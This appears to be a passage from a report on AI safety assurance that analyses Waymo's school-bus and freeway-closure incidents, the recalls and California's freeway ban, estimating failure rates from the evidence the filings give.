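On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car passed another school bus in Austin, apparently for a different reason. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved, and there were no crashes.

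This event could have happened even if the hotfix had worked as intended. The hotfix changed how the software weighs clearing the way against staying stopped, but this car stayed stopped until a remote assistant gave it wrong information. The event contradicts the claim that remote assistants can reliably tell whether a bus has its signals on.

Almost six weeks earlier, on 3 December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance at school buses and the criteria the car or the assistant uses to decide whether the car may proceed (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

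Waymo could test the claim by sending assistants recordings of buses for which engineers already know the correct answer. As with the warehouse detector, about 3,000 independent answers with no errors would support an error rate below 1 in 1,000.

A wrong "No" can send the car past children, while a wrong "Yes" only keeps it waiting, so the software could accept a "Yes" from one assistant but require two for a "No". If each assistant wrongly answered "No" once in 100 cases, and their errors were independent, both would do so once in 10,000. A blurred image could mislead both, so the actual rate would probably be higher.

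The NTSB is also investigating similar incidents in Austin, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. It has not yet determined a probable cause.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to find out whether the hotfix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA said most incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

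The hotfix could have greatly reduced the failure rate even if, as NHTSA stated, most of the incidents happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the hotfix rollout ended, whereas almost a year passed between the rollout and the query. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the first two months, and the hotfix then cut the rate by 80 per cent, from five a month to one. Over the next year there would be 12 more, so most of the 22 incidents would have happened after the fix. If the reports are accurate, however, updated cars do not always stay stopped.

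The public can't calculate the real rate. NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential and listed eight citations from the Austin district, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. A recall query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the repair failed.

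Waymo replied that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but citations are a poor measure of how often cars pass buses, because someone has to record the event and act on it. The first known event led to no citation. Few school buses run in summer, so those months provide little evidence.

In December 2025, NHTSA requested the number of times Waymo's cars had encountered a stopped school bus, which would be a more useful figure. If the cars had encountered 10,000 stopped school buses since March and passed none illegally, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate of illegal passes would be about 3 in 10,000.

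### Freeway closures

Waymo restricted its cars several times in the freeway case. In the next table, the dates up to June come from the amended filing for recall 26E035, which NHTSA published. The later counts come from the documents for recall 26E086, as reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Step in the loop |
|---|---|---|
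| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Monitor |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has measures in place for closures | Restrict |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes | Monitor |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has found and addressed the root causes | Restrict and diagnose |
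| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles | Update |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software and, from 25 June, begins to return cars to freeways | Update and deploy |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes | Monitor |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows the scope of its freeway driving | Restrict |
| 9 November | Three more entries | Monitor |
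| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways | Restrict, by order |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second freeway recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles | Diagnose and update |

Waymo's April measures were meant to improve how its cars recognise and respond to freeway closures. In May, the cars instead entered a closed lane from an open one by driving between the cones that separated the two. In the filing, Waymo attributes this to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

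A car that doesn't recognise the zone needs better perception, whereas one that recognises it and enters anyway needs different priorities. The filing does not break down the seven entries by cause.

The prioritization fault resembles the school-bus fault. In both, the car had a legitimate reason to move, either to avoid a hazard or to make way for a bus, and the software put that reason ahead of a rule that should have come first. A car might pass separate tests of hazard avoidance and lane closures and still fail when the two conflict, so engineers have to test situations in which following one rule could lead the car to break another.

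Waymo's June software addressed both causes by improving the recognition of construction zones and giving them more priority over other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a zone, which limits the harm if the other two improvements fail. A passenger in one of the May incidents told CBS News that his car had sped up near construction signs and lights (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

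### How much a quiet summer proves

Sources give different dates for Waymo's return to freeways. In the first version of its recall filing, submitted to NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo promised details once it had deployed a remedy. The amended version of 2 July gives 25 June as the start of the return. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on 29 July. The filing is the better source for when the return began, but it does not specify whether the first cars carried passengers, so Holt may be describing a later stage.

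The filing also contains no test results that would explain why Waymo judged the cars ready. By a rough calculation, 38 days without an entry, with as much freeway driving as before, would be good evidence of an improvement. The 13 spring entries happened on three days within a 38-day period. If days with entries occurred independently at that rate, the chance of another 38 days without one would be about 5 per cent.

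Rivers dates the new entries from 1 October, 14 weeks after the return began. If there were no others in between and the cars used freeways as much as in spring, Waymo would have passed this test in early August, two months before the entries resumed. Perhaps the cars encountered few closures in summer, or a later software release affected the repair. CBS News reports that Waymo extended its freeway service to Austin in September, so the cars were also driving on new roads.

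Days without an incident are therefore a weak condition for lifting this restriction. Waymo needs to count the closed lanes and ramps its cars encountered and the ones they entered, with separate counts for signs, cones and police vehicles. Otherwise, a good record at marked ramp closures could hide a poor one at cones, as the warehouse average hid the cold store.

### California's order and the second freeway recall

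California's DMV cited two recent events. In one, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* dates the Burlingame event to 5 November and the other event to 6 November. Rivers's account of the recall documents puts three entries on 9 November. If both are right, the Burlingame cars belong to the first group of eight, and the three later entries were separate. The dates matter because only entries after 6 November test the narrower scope.

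A narrower scope fails if the same fault occurs within it, or if cars don't keep to it. Three entries occurred three days later, so at least one of these happened. The DMV also noted that the November incidents came after corrective actions and despite an earlier restriction.

The DMV's order took effect on 11 November, though the agency announced it only on 17 November. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), it applies to Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working.

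Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, much as the warehouse developer went back to using a driver to test detector 1.1.

The order stays in force until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. This requirement is broader than the conditions Waymo set itself in April and May, and would also cover the attempt to pass the highway patrol.

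On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. The second follows a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but something then temporarily obstructed the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had completed the software update for the second problem on 6 November.

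Waymo was still developing the freeway remedy on 30 November, so its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The November recalls cover Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems, while the June recall covered only the fifth. Tests on fifth-generation cars alone would therefore not justify returning sixth-generation cars to freeways.

### Which claims the events tested

| Event | Reconstructed claim | Evidence from the event |
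|---|---|---|
| Release of August 2025 | Cars still stay stopped for school buses after the update | At least the first known event and the cited ones contradict it |
| Hotfix of November 2025 | Cars no longer pass a bus in order to clear the way | Waymo links no citation after 14 November to this fault; NHTSA is still examining the later incidents |
| Remote answer of January 2026 | Remote assistants recognise active signals | One wrong answer contradicts it |
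| Phoenix entries in April 2026 | Cars recognise ramp-closure signs | Six events contradict it |
| Bay Area entries in May 2026 | Cars stay out of coned-off lanes while avoiding other hazards | Seven entries contradict it |
| Return to freeways in June 2026 | Updated cars stay out of closed lanes | Eleven entries in October and November contradict it |
| Narrower scope of 6 November 2026 | Cars stay out of closed lanes under the new limits | Three entries contradict it |

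The table treats each claim as absolute. Waymo's safety case may instead allow a small rate of failures, as C2 does for the warehouse detector, in which case a few incidents would not make a claim false. But Waymo restricted freeway driving in April, paused it in May and narrowed it on 6 November without waiting for a collision, which suggests that the freeway entries were more than it was willing to accept.

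### Where each response fell short

Monitoring worked well in the school-bus case. Waymo detected an event within about a week of the update's wide release and found a cause the next month. But Waymo had already deployed the update with a fault that affected an existing safety behaviour, and it reported no restriction while it prepared the hotfix.

The hotfix removed one reason a car might pass a school bus. The larger claim, that cars stay stopped for school buses, also depends on the remote assistants and on every other part of the software that can command the car to move. After a repair like this, engineers should list all the ways the claim could still fail, just as they look for missing assumptions before deployment.

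In the freeway case, Waymo was much quicker to restrict its cars. Its committee met the day after each spring cluster, and after the May restriction its cars stayed off freeways for more than five weeks while engineers worked on the software. The weakness was in the decision to return, since the April measures did not prevent the May entries and the June software did not prevent the autumn ones.

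Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes Waymo calling its November recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology as it expands to more complex driving environments. This is partly true, because a company that reports faults and withdraws its cars is doing what the assurance loop requires. But closed freeway lanes were a known problem by October, and a third round of entries into them is a reason to question how Waymo finds causes and judges repairs, as well as the software. A repeated failure after a fix is the warehouse developer's fifth trigger for a full reassessment.

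### What the filings leave out

Waymo left the field for describing the cause blank in both the school-bus filing and the June freeway filing. Elsewhere in the school-bus form, it explains the fault in enough detail to reconstruct how it happened. For the freeway entries, it joins the two possible causes with "and/or".

The school-bus filing describes the hotfix's validation as successful but omits the number of tests, the pass mark and the range of situations tested. Neither filing gives the number of buses or closures the cars handled correctly, so readers cannot calculate failure rates. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 13 times in 38 days in spring and 11 times in 40 days in autumn. The recalled fleet had grown by 16 per cent, but without the number of freeway miles, nobody outside the company can tell whether the cars had improved.

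NHTSA's December 2025 information request covers many of these gaps for the school-bus case. The agency asked for the software version in each incident, the conditions in which each car may operate, the tests and the criteria for judging them, and every relevant design change since March 2020, with the reason for it. These items are similar to the fields of a claim record, so a company that keeps such records could answer most of the questions directly. NHTSA could then check whether the evidence for a repair came from the software version on the road.

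### Waymo's overall crash record

In June 2026, Waymo claimed that its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers did, and 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. By September, it claimed 95 per cent fewer serious crashes. These are the company's own comparisons, and they depend on how well the human benchmark matches the places and conditions its cars drive in.

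The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that the newspaper's separate analysis of federal data found Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company had also put more cars on the road. The analysis supports a claim that Waymo is improving over time, which is different from Waymo's claim to be safer than people.

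The two recalls are compatible with a good crash record. At two million miles a week, Waymo's cars drove about 14.6 million miles between the first and last of the 12 school-bus citations, or about 1.2 million miles per citation. None of those events was a crash, so they did not affect the crash rate.

The lack of collisions is also weak evidence that passing a bus is harmless. With no collisions in 12 independent events, the 95 per cent upper limit on the chance of a collision is 22 per cent per event. Even if the chance were 1 in 100, 12 events would produce no collisions 89 per cent of the time.

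The crash record therefore can't replace evidence for the claims about buses and closed lanes, but it is relevant to how broad a restriction should be. If Waymo's cars cause far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, stopping the whole fleet could put people at greater risk, because some passengers would switch to more dangerous cars. California's order avoids much of this problem by keeping the cars off the roads where they repeatedly failed while letting them continue on surface streets.
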